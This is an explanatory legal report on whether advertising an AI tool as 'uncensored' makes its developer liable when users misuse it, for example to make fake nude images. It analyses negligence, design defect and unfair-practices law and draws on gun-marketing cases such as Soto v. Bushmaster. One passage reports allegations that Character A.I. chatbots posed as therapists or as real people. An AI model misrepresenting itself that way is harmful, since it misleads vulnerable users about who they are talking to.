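# Can the way an AI product is marketed create liability for its misuse?

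## How a company can be liable for what its users do

Most developers of artificial intelligence systems try to make them refuse certain requests, such as requests for sexual images of real people. Some developers instead promote a product or setting as producing what other AI systems refuse. They call it "uncensored" or give it a name like "spicy mode", as Elon Musk's company xAI did with its Grok system. This report calls any such product or setting an uncensored mode. When someone misuses an uncensored mode, meaning they use it to harm another person or break the law, the victim may want to sue the developer as well as the user, and her lawyers will point to the advertising. American courts have decided little about that argument in AI cases, so most of the rules come from the larger body of decisions about taxis, phone apps and guns.

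Suppose a developer sells an image tool under the slogan "Makes what the others won't". The tool has a button labelled No Limits, and the founder has posted online that prudes run the rival companies. The terms of use forbid unlawful images. A university student uploads a photograph of a classmate, presses the button, gets a realistic fake nude and sends it to everyone on their course. Both are adults. The classmate stops attending and pays for therapy. Prosecutors can charge the student under the Take It Down Act, a federal law enacted in May 2025, but that law gives victims no damages, as Baldocchi points out in *Defective by Design?*. The classmate can sue the student, but he has no money. It is harder to say whether she can sue the developer.

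She cannot sue the tool itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the law treats an AI system as property, so only a person or a company can be liable for the harm. The paper is mainly concerned with software that acts so independently that no human seems to have foreseen or intended the result. That concern applies only slightly to the image tool, because the student got exactly what he asked for.

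### Negligence, and the user's crime

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc.* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court listed the usual four elements: a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and an actual injury. The classmate would say that the developer owed care to the people whose photographs its customers might upload, and that it breached this duty by selling the tool without a filter to block fake nudes of them. Her injury is real, but American courts award damages for purely emotional harm much more sparingly than for physical injury. This problem arises in any fake-nude case, regardless of how the developer advertised.

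Causation requires both cause in fact and proximate cause. Cause in fact means that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If the student could have made the same picture with a rival's tool in five minutes, the developer will argue that the harm would have happened anyway. Proximate cause limits how far back along a chain of causes courts will assign liability. In Connecticut, the test is whether the harm was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk created by the defendant's carelessness. A reasonable maker must have been able to expect that general kind of harm, but the developer need not have imagined this student or this picture.

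Many people would blame only the student. The Tulane Law Review article *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* describes the same reaction in first-year law students, and two defences that reflect it. A company can argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from harm. It can also argue that the crime was a superseding cause, an intervening event that relieves the careless party of responsibility.

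*Snell* shows how hard the superseding-cause defence can be to apply. A driver left his taxi unlocked, with the keys in the ignition, in a part of Norwalk with significant crime. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana stole it, hit a car in Stamford and, while trying to get away, drove onto the pavement and severely injured Brenda Snell. The jury found that both the theft and an accident were foreseeable, and that the driver's carelessness was a proximate cause of her injuries. But it also found that the accident lay outside the risk he had created, so the defendants owed nothing. The state's highest court ordered a new trial, because under Connecticut law a jury cannot find both that carelessness was a proximate cause and that something else superseded it.

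The court explained that a third party's crime does not protect a careless defendant if the likelihood of that crime was part of what made the conduct careless. Someone who leaves a hole in a pavement is liable if one pedestrian clumsily knocks another into it, but not if the pedestrian pushes the other in on purpose. The injuries are identical, but the risk of deliberate pushing is not what makes leaving a hole careless. By contrast, a store with a badly lit, badly guarded car park in a high-crime area may be liable for a customer's murder there, because its carelessness lay in giving criminals the opportunity.

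The image tool case looks more like the car park case. If leaving out the filter was careless, it was careless because somebody would use the tool to make a fake nude image of a real person. If the student had instead used the tool to forge a staff badge and then burgled the library, the developer would have a much better defence.

Courts have a practical reason to keep the defence. Connecticut's statute does not let a jury divide damages between a careless defendant and a reckless or deliberate one. A developer only slightly at fault could therefore owe the full amount, while the student, who has no money, pays nothing.

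Software makers have already tried a broader defence, that they owe no duty when a user deliberately does wrong. Justice Colvin (2022), writing for the Supreme Court of Georgia, rejected it in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc*. According to the complaint, a driver was going 107 miles an hour when she hit Wentworth Maynard's car, and had just told her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 and post it on Snapchat. The app's Speed Filter put the user's real speed on a photograph. An appeals court had held that a maker's duty to design safe products does not extend to people injured by someone else's intentional misuse. Colvin found no such blanket exception in Georgia law. Deliberate misuse is one fact to consider in deciding what the maker could foresee, and foreseeability is relevant to duty, breach and proximate cause.

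Snap's terms of use prohibited illegal activity, and a pop-up warned users, "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive". The trial judge thought the driver's disregard of them broke the chain of causation. Colvin listed the warning among the allegations suggesting that Snap could foresee the danger, alongside claims that it knew users treated reaching 100 miles an hour as a game and knew of at least one earlier crash. The image tool's terms of use might work against its developer in the same way. Goldman, in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, objects that the ruling creates legal risk for every internet service, since criminals will inevitably misuse their tools. He has a point, because it is easy to call a misuse foreseeable. Georgia limits this by requiring that the harm be a "probable" result, which its courts read as likely enough that a prudent person would not run the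 risk.

### Bad designs, missing warnings and unfair selling

The classmate could also claim a design defect, which is a flaw in how a company planned a product that makes it unreasonably dangerous. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, contains a version of the test that most states now use in some form. The jury asks whether a reasonable safer design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. It weighs the added safety against the drawbacks, including higher cost and lost usefulness. Here the safer design is the filter. The developer will reply that filters also block medical drawings and lawful adult art, but its slogan, "the others won't", weakens that reply because it suggests that rivals sell a working product with the filter in.

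An older test asks whether the product met its users' reasonable expectations. New Jersey's example of a product that fails is a bicycle whose brakes do not hold. An uncensored mode would probably pass, because the student who expected a fake nude received one. New Jersey reserves this test for rare cases. Otherwise, its juries assume that the maker knew the product's dangers, unless the maker proves that nobody could have known them. An advertisement that reveals what the developer knew therefore helps the plaintiff less in a product liability claim than in ordinary negligence, where the plaintiff has to show what the company could foresee.

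Courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a mother sued over the Character A.I. chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who used it, killed himself. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the app as a product where her claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls that line illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The line is harder to draw for an image generator than for most software, since its harmful output is a picture.

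In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that a maker did not tell people about a danger and that a warning would have prevented the injury. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the risks, and the judge found this sufficient for the claim to proceed. The claim is a poor fit for deliberate misuse. The student knew he was humiliating someone, so he would have learned nothing from a warning. Georgia's courts list "marketing/packaging defects" as a category of product defect, but lawyers generally use "marketing defect" to mean inadequate warnings or instructions, not an advertisement that encourages misuse.

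State unfair trade practices statutes prohibit unfair or deceptive business conduct and apply directly to selling. The Connecticut General Statutes' *Unfair trade practices prohibited. Legislative intent* (2023) forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade and directs courts to follow federal interpretations of Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the national equivalent. The statutory definition of trade begins with advertising, according to the handbook chapter *Connecticut*. Either a private person or the state agency can bring a case. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)* adds that the statute need not list the practice by name.

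The difference between "unfair" and "deceptive" matters a great deal for uncensored modes. Deception is the more familiar complaint against technology companies. The ABA Journal, in *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, reports that state consumer laws might apply where a developer misrepresents its product's safety or function. But the image tool's slogan is true, because the developer promised to make what others would not and did so. The classmate would therefore have to argue that the promotion was unfair. Connecticut's courts judge unfairness partly by whether a practice offends public policy or is unethical or oppressive, according to a summary by ELFA, an equipment-finance trade association. These criteria are broad enough that a judge could rule either way.

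### What marketing can do in a lawsuit

Marketing can play three roles in the classmate's case. First, she can bring a wrongful marketing claim, arguing that the promotion was itself unlawful and led to the harm. Claims of this kind went forward despite the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, the federal statute that bars most suits against gun companies over crimes committed with their products. Under this argument, the company's wrongful act is using the slogan, and the tool's design might be lawful.

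She can also base her claim on a different wrong, most naturally the developer's failure to include a filter, and use the slogan, the button and the founder's post to help prove it. These are examples of positioning evidence, which consists of advertisements, feature names, launch posts and executives' statements that show which customers and uses a company sold its product for. Such evidence makes it hard for the developer to say that it never expected such requests, or that the missing filter was an oversight.

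The marketing may also have been a cause of the misuse, if it gave the student the idea or led him to this tool. A wrongful marketing claim depends on that link. If he never saw the slogan and picked the tool at random from a list, the marketing claim is weak, but a design claim is unaffected because the filter was missing either way. Judges can be strict about the link. Colvin cited a 1965 Georgia case in which workers at a service station made loud noises to attract customers, and a passing motorist crashed. The court held that the advertising was not a proximate cause, since it was unlikely to lead a driver to disregard his own safety and break traffic laws. The image tool's slogan is more closely related to what the student did than noise at a petrol station is to bad driving, but it would take evidence to show how much more closely.

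Marketing here means what a developer shows the public to sell its product, including advertisements, feature names and executives' public posts. It does not include internal documents or system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything), because customers do not ordinarily see them and so cannot have been attracted by them. Both may still be excellent evidence. In *Garcia*, the complaint described concerns that Google employees had raised about an earlier chatbot, and the judge relied on allegations of this sort in finding that the defendants could have owed a duty.

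Some material is hard to classify as either marketing or part of the product. Character A.I. offered characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist", and others that insisted they were real people. The Florida court accepted these as allegations of deceptive conduct under the state's trade practices statute. Goldman thinks they were not marketing, and that the therapist characters were closer to gameplay. The No Limits button is easier to classify as marketing, because the developer chose the label to sell what the button gives access to.

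### What an early win proves

Most of the AI rulings so far come from the opening stage of a lawsuit. The plaintiff files a complaint describing what happened, and the defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at once. In deciding that motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, which is how internal memos come to light. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, where the judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to decide. Trial comes next, then appeal.

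A plaintiff who defeats a motion to dismiss has shown only that the law could give her a remedy if her story is true. To survive the motion in federal court, she must allege facts that make her claim plausible, while Georgia courts let a case proceed unless she could not win on any facts she might prove within her complaint. *Maynard* established that Georgia has no blanket exception for deliberate misuse, a ruling of law that the evidence cannot change. Whether Snap knew about the 100-mile-an-hour game was still to be proved. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the case as apparently ongoing more than ten years after the crash.

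*Garcia* gives later plaintiffs less to rely on. The judge left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. Goldman identifies several findings that evidence could reverse. For example, the judge inferred that Google knew the product was defective because its employees had raised concerns in 2021, but the court had not yet been able to hear what either company had done about them. The free-speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. A doubtful ruling by one trial judge can therefore stand for a long time, and other plaintiffs will cite it in the meantime.

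A jury verdict is stronger evidence of what these laws can do. In March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, jurors found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act thousands of times, and the penalties came to $375 million (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. The verdict helps the classmate less than the size of the penalties suggests, because much of the case was about Meta hiding what it knew of the dangers to children, and the image tool's developer hid nothing. Jurors also found that Meta had unconscionably taken advantage of children's inexperience. That theory doesn't require a false statement, but the classmate was never the developer's customer.

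People hold roughly three views on whether a developer is liable when a user misuses its AI tool. The first is that promoting the tool for tasks that others refuse can itself be wrongful, and can make the developer liable for the misuse that follows. The second is that the wrong, if there is one, lies in the tool's design, and the promotion is evidence of what the developer foresaw and chose. The third is that only the user is responsible, however the developer advertised the tool.

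## How marketing claims against gunmakers got past federal immunity

Most American court decisions on wrongful marketing claims come from lawsuits over shootings. By the mid-1990s, victims and their families were suing gunmakers over how the companies promoted and distributed their products. Two prominent suits failed in 2001, and in 2005 Congress barred most new ones by passing the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA). In 2019, however, the Connecticut Supreme Court allowed families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims to sue a gunmaker over its advertising.

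### The suits that failed before 2005

In July 1993, Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office tower, then killed himself. Two of his three guns were TEC-DC9 pistols from Navegar, a Miami company. Navegar had claimed in a catalogue that the pistol's finish gave "excellent resistance to finger prints", in a list that also mentioned rust and gun cleaners. Its brochure for shops carried the slogan "Weapons that are as tough as your toughest customer." According to FindLaw's *California Supreme Court Turns Back Gun Foes in Merrill v. Navegar*, the company's head of sales and marketing testified that he welcomed negative news stories about the gun because they increased sales.

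This is vivid evidence of how Navegar positioned the pistol, but the victims lost. Justice Chin (2001), in *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.*, wrote for the California Supreme Court that a state statute blocked their negligence claim. The statute, which California repealed the following year, barred anyone from winning a product liability case against a gunmaker by arguing that a gun's benefits did not outweigh its dangers. The victims argued that Navegar should never have sold the pistol to the general public because it was useless for sport or self-defence and well suited to mass killing. Chin held that their negligence claim relied on the argument the statute barred.

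The victims had also claimed that Navegar broke California's assault weapons law by advertising the pistol there, and that the advertising helped lead Ferri to buy it. The trial judge rejected this claim because they had no real evidence that any advertisement had influenced him, and they did not appeal on that point. Ferri had bought his pistols in Nevada, apparently without knowing the brand before he went to buy them. Police found a Navegar catalogue in his flat, but it had a single fold, like the copies that came with each new gun, and this edition advertised resistance to sweat instead of fingerprints.

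On the negligence claim, the victims' lawyers in *Merrill* said it did not matter whether Ferri had seen an advertisement. They wanted the advertisements only to show what Navegar knew about its market. In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*, the Sandy Hook case, Justice Palmer (2019) noted that the *Merrill* plaintiffs had disclaimed any complaint about what the advertisements said and had no evidence that Ferri had ever seen them. Palmer therefore read *Merrill* as leaving open whether a company could be liable for promoting a gun for criminal use.

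The New York case began in 1995, when relatives of handgun victims sued 49 manufacturers in federal court. They used "marketing" mainly to mean distribution. They alleged that the companies shipped more guns to states with weak laws than those states could absorb, knew that the surplus would reach criminals elsewhere, and did nothing to make distributors and shops more careful. Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, joined the case. Nobody ever found the gun, though there was evidence that the friend had bought it out of the boot of a car.

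After a four-week trial, the jury found that 15 of the 25 companies still in the case had distributed their guns carelessly. It awarded damages against only three of them, including $3.95 million for Fox. Because nobody knew which company had made the gun that injured Fox, each of the three owed damages according to its share of the national handgun market. Beretta, with 6.03% of the market, owed $241,000.

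The companies appealed, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court, asked New York's highest court whether they had owed the victims a duty of care. The New York Court of Appeals answered in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001) that they had not. In New York, foreseeability determines only how far a duty extends once something else, such as the relationship between a landlord and a tenant, has created one. The court feared that without that limit, any of thousands of gunshot victims could sue, even though the gun might have passed through a distributor, a shop, several owners and a thief after leaving the factory. The Second Circuit followed this answer a few months later in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001).

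The New York Court of Appeals also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that different marketing would probably have prevented their injuries, or that particular kinds of dealer supplied a disproportionate number of crime guns. The court suggested that a manufacturer might have a duty to stop supplying distributors if it knew, or had reason to know, that they regularly sold large numbers of guns to traffickers. But these plaintiffs had objected to broad categories of sale instead.

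An AI developer could use only part of this reasoning against the classmate in the fake-nude example. The student got the image tool directly from the developer, with no distributor or thief in between. But users could target anyone whose photograph is online, so the pool of possible plaintiffs is even larger.

### What the PLCAA bars and what it allows

The PLCAA bars "qualified civil liability actions" from federal and state courts, and it required judges to dismiss any already pending. The term covers civil suits against makers and sellers of guns or ammunition, and against their trade associations, over harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of the product. Congress wrote in the statute that it wanted to end suits over harm "solely caused" by such misuse when the gun had worked as its maker intended.

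Six kinds of case can still go ahead:

- a victim's suit against someone convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a violent or drug-trafficking crime
- a suit against a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows or should know is likely to use it dangerously, or for negligence per se, which means carelessness that consists of breaking a safety law
- a suit that fits the predicate exception
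- a suit for breach of contract or warranty in connection with the purchase
- a suit over death, injury or property damage that results directly from a defect in the gun's design or manufacture
- a case that the US Attorney General brings to enforce federal gun laws

The exception for defects is of little use to crime victims. If someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, the statute treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the injury. A person shot by a robber therefore cannot sue over the gun's design, although an owner whose gun goes off when he drops it can. This limit gave victims' lawyers a reason to look at how companies sold their guns.

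The predicate exception is named for the predicate, the other statute that the company must have broken. The exception applies only if a manufacturer or seller knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale ..." the gun, so a breach of the judge-made law of negligence is not enough. The violation must also have been "a proximate cause" of the harm. The word "a" allows for the shooter's crime to be another proximate cause.

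Congress added two examples, both involving misconduct in the gun trade. One is a company that knowingly falsifies the records gun sellers must keep or omits required entries. The other is a company that helps sell a gun to someone it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, cannot legally have one. The Connecticut court had to decide whether the exception also covers a company whose advertising breaks a general consumer law that does not mention guns.

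### The Sandy Hook complaint

On December 14, 2012, 20-year-old Adam Lanza shot his way into Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. In less than four and a half minutes, he fired at least 154 rounds from a Bushmaster XM15-E2S, an AR-15-type semi-automatic rifle, and killed 20 first-grade children and six staff members. His mother had bought the rifle in March 2010 from a shop in East Windsor.

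In 2014, the estates of nine victims sued the companies behind the Bushmaster brand (collectively "Remington"), the rifle's distributor and the shop. The trial judge struck the whole complaint on a motion to strike, Connecticut's counterpart to a motion to dismiss. In March 2019, the Connecticut Supreme Court reinstated one part of it by four votes to three.

According to the complaint, Remington used catalogues and advertisements that showed soldiers on jungle patrol with Bushmaster rifles, and claimed that elite units such as the Navy SEALs had used the AR-15. It called civilian rifles "the ultimate combat weapons system" and praised their "military proven performance". One advertisement showed a close-up of an AR-15 with the words "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." The catalogue offered the rifle with a 30-round magazine as standard, and the families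 said the companies did not sell guns for hunting or target shooting that way.

None of these advertisements told anyone to commit a crime. The families argued that the companies had promoted the rifle to civilians for attacking people, and that a civilian who attacks people is necessarily breaking the law. A jury might have accepted that argument, or it might have decided that the advertisements were military fantasy that many buyers enjoy without shooting anyone. Palmer acknowledged that the companies had not run advertisements glorifying school shootings, but thought that the same legal principles applied.

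### The claims that failed and the one that survived

The families' broadest argument was that the companies should not have sold this kind of rifle to civilians. They first framed it as negligent entrustment, a claim dating to an 1816 English case in which a man sent a young girl to fetch a loaded gun and she accidentally shot a child. Connecticut law requires the supplier to have reason to think that the direct recipient of a dangerous object is likely to misuse it. Nobody alleged that there was reason to think this of Lanza's mother, who bought the rifle.

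The families asked the court to loosen the rule and require only that the gun would foreseeably reach a dangerous user. They argued that this was foreseeable because buyers often share rifles with their sons, and some young men use them for mass shootings. Palmer refused because that reasoning would make every sale of an assault rifle to a civilian negligent.

The families also argued that selling the rifle to civilians was an unfair trade practice. This claim came too late because Connecticut's unfair trade practices statute has a three-year time limit, and they sued more than four years after the shop sold the rifle. Palmer added that the claim would have failed even if they had sued in time, because the PLCAA, the state's product liability statute or both would have barred it.

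Only the advertising claim survived. The families alleged that the companies had violated the unfair trade practices statute by promoting the rifle to civilians for offensive, military-style missions, and that this had contributed to the massacre. The time limit did not bar this claim, because the complaint could be read as alleging that the advertising was still running at the time of the shooting.

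Connecticut's broad criteria for unfairness, which include whether a practice is "unscrupulous", come from the "cigarette rule" in a 1964 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy on tobacco advertising. Federal law has since adopted a stricter test, under which a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Nobody had asked the Connecticut court to adopt the stricter test, and Palmer thought the families' allegations would satisfy either one.

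The companies argued that only customers, competitors and others with a business relationship could sue. Connecticut's original 1973 statute did require private plaintiffs to have bought or leased something, but legislators later removed that requirement. Now "any person" who loses money or property because of an unfair practice can sue. The court limits this by requiring a fairly direct link between the practice and the injury. In 2001, it rejected a claim by the city of Bridgeport, which wanted gunmakers to pay for the police and emergency services that gun violence made necessary. The Sandy Hook victims' claim was much more direct because they were the people who were shot.

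Palmer also argued that people who aren't customers should be able to sue over this kind of advertising. False advertising mainly hurts the customers who believe it, but advertising that encourages illegal or dangerous behaviour is at least as likely to hurt someone else. If a car advertisement glamorises reckless driving, a viewer might imitate it in a car he already owns and hit a pedestrian. This reasoning helps the classmate in the fake-nude case, who was never the developer's customer.

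The classmate's type of injury could still be a problem for her claim. The court allowed the families to seek damages for personal injuries that resulted directly from wrongful advertising, but declined to say when else the statute might cover personal injury. Most of the federal examples it relied on involved physical danger, such as FTC actions against advertisements that showed children riding bicycles unsafely, using a hairdryer near a full sink or trying to cook without close supervision. The classmate's therapy bills would probably count as a financial loss, but *Soto* does not establish that she could also recover for her distress.

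Another objection rested on Connecticut's product liability statute, which replaces other claims for harm from a defective product. A plaintiff therefore cannot relabel a complaint about bad design as one about unfair selling. Palmer held that the families had not done this, because they did not allege that the rifle was defective or lacked a warning. A plaintiff who objects to both a product and its advertising would have to keep the two complaints separate.

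### Why the justices disagreed about "applicable"

The families had a valid claim under state law, but it could proceed only if the unfair trade practices statute was "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. Palmer started from the main dictionary definition of "applicable", "capable of being applied". A law about unfair conduct in any trade can be applied to the gun trade. If Congress had wanted to cover only laws specifically about guns, it could have added a word such as "expressly" or "exclusively", as it had in other statutes.

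Palmer's best argument was that, on the companies' reading, Congress had included the word "marketing" in the exception when hardly any laws specifically regulated gun marketing. In 2005, no federal statute did so, and only a handful of states had laws that touched on gun advertising. California, for instance, restricted gun advertisements at certain transport stations. Governments mostly policed advertising through general statutes such as Connecticut's, and had already used them against gun sellers. In the early 1970s, the FTC settled with three gun companies accused of stopping dealers from advertising low prices.

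The companies replied that both examples in the exception are about gun laws, so the exception should cover only gun laws. Palmer pointed to the bill's history in response. Earlier versions, in 2001 and 2003, had the same exception without the examples. In 2002, two snipers killed people around Washington with a Bushmaster rifle that one of them had allegedly stolen from a dealer with lax inventory controls. The victims' families sued the dealer, and the suit ended in a $2.5 million settlement. Opponents of the bill said it would have blocked that suit. Palmer concluded that the bill's supporters added the examples to answer this criticism, not to narrow the exception.

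Another 2005 bill, which would have protected fast-food companies from suits over obesity, supported Palmer's reading. Its exception was worded much like the one for guns, and a House committee report said that violations of state deceptive trade practices laws could fall within it. The bill never became law, but nearly all the sponsors of the Senate version also sponsored the PLCAA.

If every general statute counted, the exception could leave little of the immunity intact, because plaintiffs could nearly always find some broad law to cite. Palmer accepted that the exception needed a limit, but he found the families' claim narrow enough to fit within it. They objected to how one group of companies had advertised one line of rifles, and he would have treated a claim that every sale was unlawful differently. He also relied on the presumption that Congress does not take away the states' traditional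 power over harmful advertising unless it makes this clear.

Justice Robinson (2019), joined by two colleagues, dissented on this question in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*. He agreed that the word "applicable" was ambiguous, but he would have limited the exception to laws specifically about selling and marketing guns. He pointed out that if any law capable of covering a gun sale were enough, Congress would not have needed to give examples. Courts also usually read exceptions narrowly, so that they do not defeat the main rule. A federal appeals court in California had taken a similar approach in 2009, holding that the state's general negligence and nuisance laws did not qualify even though they were written into statute.

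Robinson also found it implausible that Congress had blocked ordinary negligence claims while leaving gunmakers exposed to a standard as loose as "unscrupulous". Senators had rejected an exception for gross negligence, and some objected that lawyers would allege it in every case. Orrin Hatch, who supported the bill, had complained about lawsuits "citing deceptive marketing or some other pretext". Edward Kennedy, who opposed it, had warned that it would protect companies that promoted military-style weapons for use in urban battles.

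Palmer had argued that even the PLCAA's strongest supporters would not want to protect a company whose advertisements glorified school shootings and inspired one. Robinson doubted that the Congress of 2005 would have made such a company legally liable.

Robinson's reading of the statute gives the word "marketing" very little effect, while Palmer's lets plaintiffs use a vague state standard to get around a law that Congress passed partly because it distrusted vague standards. Neither judge explains how a company can "knowingly" violate a rule against being unscrupulous when no court has yet said what the rule means for gun advertising. Other courts have since divided over whether to follow *Soto*.

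### Causation and advertising that promotes crime

The families alleged that Lanza had dreamed since childhood of joining the Army Rangers and was therefore especially receptive to military advertising. They said he had a choice of weapons, including at least three handguns, a shotgun and two bolt-action rifles, and chose the Bushmaster partly because its marketing associated it with the military.

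Palmer thought the advertising might have caused deaths either by inspiring the attack or by leading Lanza to choose a deadlier weapon. The second theory would apply even if Lanza would have carried out an attack without the advertisements. But Palmer warned that proving causation at trial might be a "Herculean task". Lanza's mother had bought the rifle, and Palmer's summary of the complaint does not identify any advertisement that Lanza had seen.

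The First Amendment protects advertising to some extent, but not when it proposes an illegal transaction or encourages illegal activity. Because the complaint alleged that the companies had promoted illegal attacks, Palmer held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim at this stage. A company could raise the defense again later by showing that its advertisements encouraged only lawful use.

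Palmer used cars and baseball bats to show what the claim covered. Members of Congress had worried that, without immunity for gunmakers, carmakers would have to pay for drunk driving and sports companies for assaults with bats. Palmer agreed that merely selling a car or a bat should not make a company liable. He distinguished those sales from cases where a carmaker advertised its safety features as ideal for drunk drivers, or a shop's advertisements encouraged high-school players to throw their bats at the opposing pitcher.

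### The settlement and what a plaintiff must show

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in November 2019. Remington filed for bankruptcy the following year, and in February 2022 its insurers agreed to pay the nine families $73 million. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided whether the advertisements were unlawful or whether they influenced Lanza. The payment suggests the insurers saw a serious risk of losing, but settling also spared them the cost of a trial.

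To bring the same kind of claim over another product, a plaintiff would need to show that:

1. A statute prohibits unfair business practices in general terms, and people who were never the company's customers can sue under it.
2. The company promoted a dangerous product for an illegal use. The Connecticut court did not say that it is unlawful to advertise a dangerous product in a tasteless way.
3. The complaint is about that promotion. Objections to the product's design, or to the company selling it at all, are separate claims and may fail for separate reasons.
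4. The promotion took place within the time limit, which is three years in Connecticut.
5. The promotion influenced the person who did the harm. It may have prompted the act, or led that person to choose a product that made the harm worse.
6. The plaintiff is a direct victim, has lost money or property, and suffered a kind of injury that the statute covers.
7. If the industry has a statutory immunity, the claim fits an exception to it. Against a gunmaker, the plaintiff must also prove that the company broke the law knowingly.

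## How far courts have followed the Sandy Hook ruling

Only judges in Connecticut have to follow *Soto*. It is a state court's reading of a federal statute, which the US Supreme Court could interpret differently for the whole country. The Supreme Court's first PLCAA case, decided in 2025, was about gun trafficking to Mexico, and the justices did not say whether a general consumer law can satisfy the predicate exception. Several lower courts have agreed with Palmer that it can. Courts have been stricter about statutes that simply require people to behave reasonably.

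### Which statutes count as "applicable"

Two federal appeals courts had interpreted the word "applicable" before *Soto*. In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), the city alleged that gun companies knew their products were reaching the illegal market and did nothing to stop it. The city relied on New York's criminal nuisance statute, which does not mention guns but forbids unlawful or unreasonable conduct that endangers a considerable number of people. The Second Circuit rejected both the city's view that a law is "applicable" whenever a court could apply it and the companies' view that only laws expressly about guns count.

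The court accepted three kinds of statute, which Everytown Law's *IV. Predicate Exception*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers from a gun-control group, sets out:

- laws that expressly regulate firearms
- laws that courts have already applied to selling and marketing firearms
- laws that do not mention firearms but clearly "implicate" their purchase and sale

The nuisance statute did not fit any of them.

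The other case, *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In 1999, a white supremacist wounded five people at a Jewish community centre in Los Angeles and then killed Joseph Ileto, a postal worker. Ileto's family and several survivors sued the companies that had made and distributed the gunman's guns. They alleged that the companies deliberately supplied more guns than lawful buyers wanted, so that the surplus reached criminals. Much the same claim had failed in New York in *Hamilton*.

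California, unlike most states, has written its general rules on negligence and nuisance into statute, so the plaintiffs in *Ileto* could argue that the companies had broken a statute. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not enough to exempt their claims from the PLCAA. California judges still develop those rules case by case, as judges do in states that never wrote them down, and Congress had passed the PLCAA to stop judges from expanding gunmakers' liability in that way. In debate, members of Congress had mentioned *Ileto* as a suit the bill would block.

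*Ileto* and *Soto* are easier to reconcile than they may appear, though lawyers for gun companies often cite *Ileto* against claims like the one in *Soto*. The Ninth Circuit also refused to limit the exception to laws exclusively about guns, and it had no consumer protection law before it. The rules it held to be outside the exception apply to anyone who behaves carelessly, while a law against unfair or deceptive trade applies only to people who are selling something.

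A federal judge in Nevada, who had to follow *Ileto*, used this distinction in *Prescott v. Slide Fire Solutions* (2019). Victims of the 2017 shooting at the Route 91 Harvest music festival in Las Vegas had sued the company that made and marketed the gunman's bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The judge held that Nevada's Deceptive Trade Practices Act could trigger the exception because it specifically regulates the sale and marketing of goods, and the victims' negligence claim went forward on that basis. In 2023, a federal judge in Texas reached the same conclusion about that state's deceptive practices law.

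A New York appeals court agreed with the Sandy Hook ruling in *Salter v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a case about the 2022 killings at a Buffalo supermarket. New York's laws against deceptive practices and false advertising do not mention guns, but the court held that they qualify because they specifically regulate how products are sold and marketed. An Indiana appeals court went further in 2007 by accepting the state's general public nuisance statute, a result that would be hard to defend under *Ileto*.

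These rulings help Palmer's side, but the Nevada, Texas and New York cases involved laws aimed mainly at deception, while the claim in *Soto* was about unfairness. A company has fairly clear notice of what a ban on false statements forbids, and much less notice of what is forbidden by a ban on "unscrupulous" conduct, the standard that Robinson thought too loose. A judge could therefore accept those three rulings and still reject *Soto*. The classmate in the fake-nude example would need an unfairness claim, the more controversial kind, because the image tool's slogan is true.

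A plaintiff who meets the exception also needs a claim under state law, because the PLCAA does not create one, and must satisfy that claim's conditions. In *Goldstein v. Earnest* (2021), a case about a shooting at a synagogue near San Diego, a California judge held that the state's unfair competition law applied to gun marketing but dismissed the claim under it because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring it.

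The claim can also arise under a different law from the one the seller allegedly broke. After a felon ambushed firefighters in New York State on Christmas Eve 2012, their representatives brought a negligence claim against the shop that had sold the gun, alleging that it had violated the federal Gun Control Act. A judge let the case continue in 2014, even though private people cannot sue under the provisions the plaintiffs cited.

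### Laws written for the gun industry

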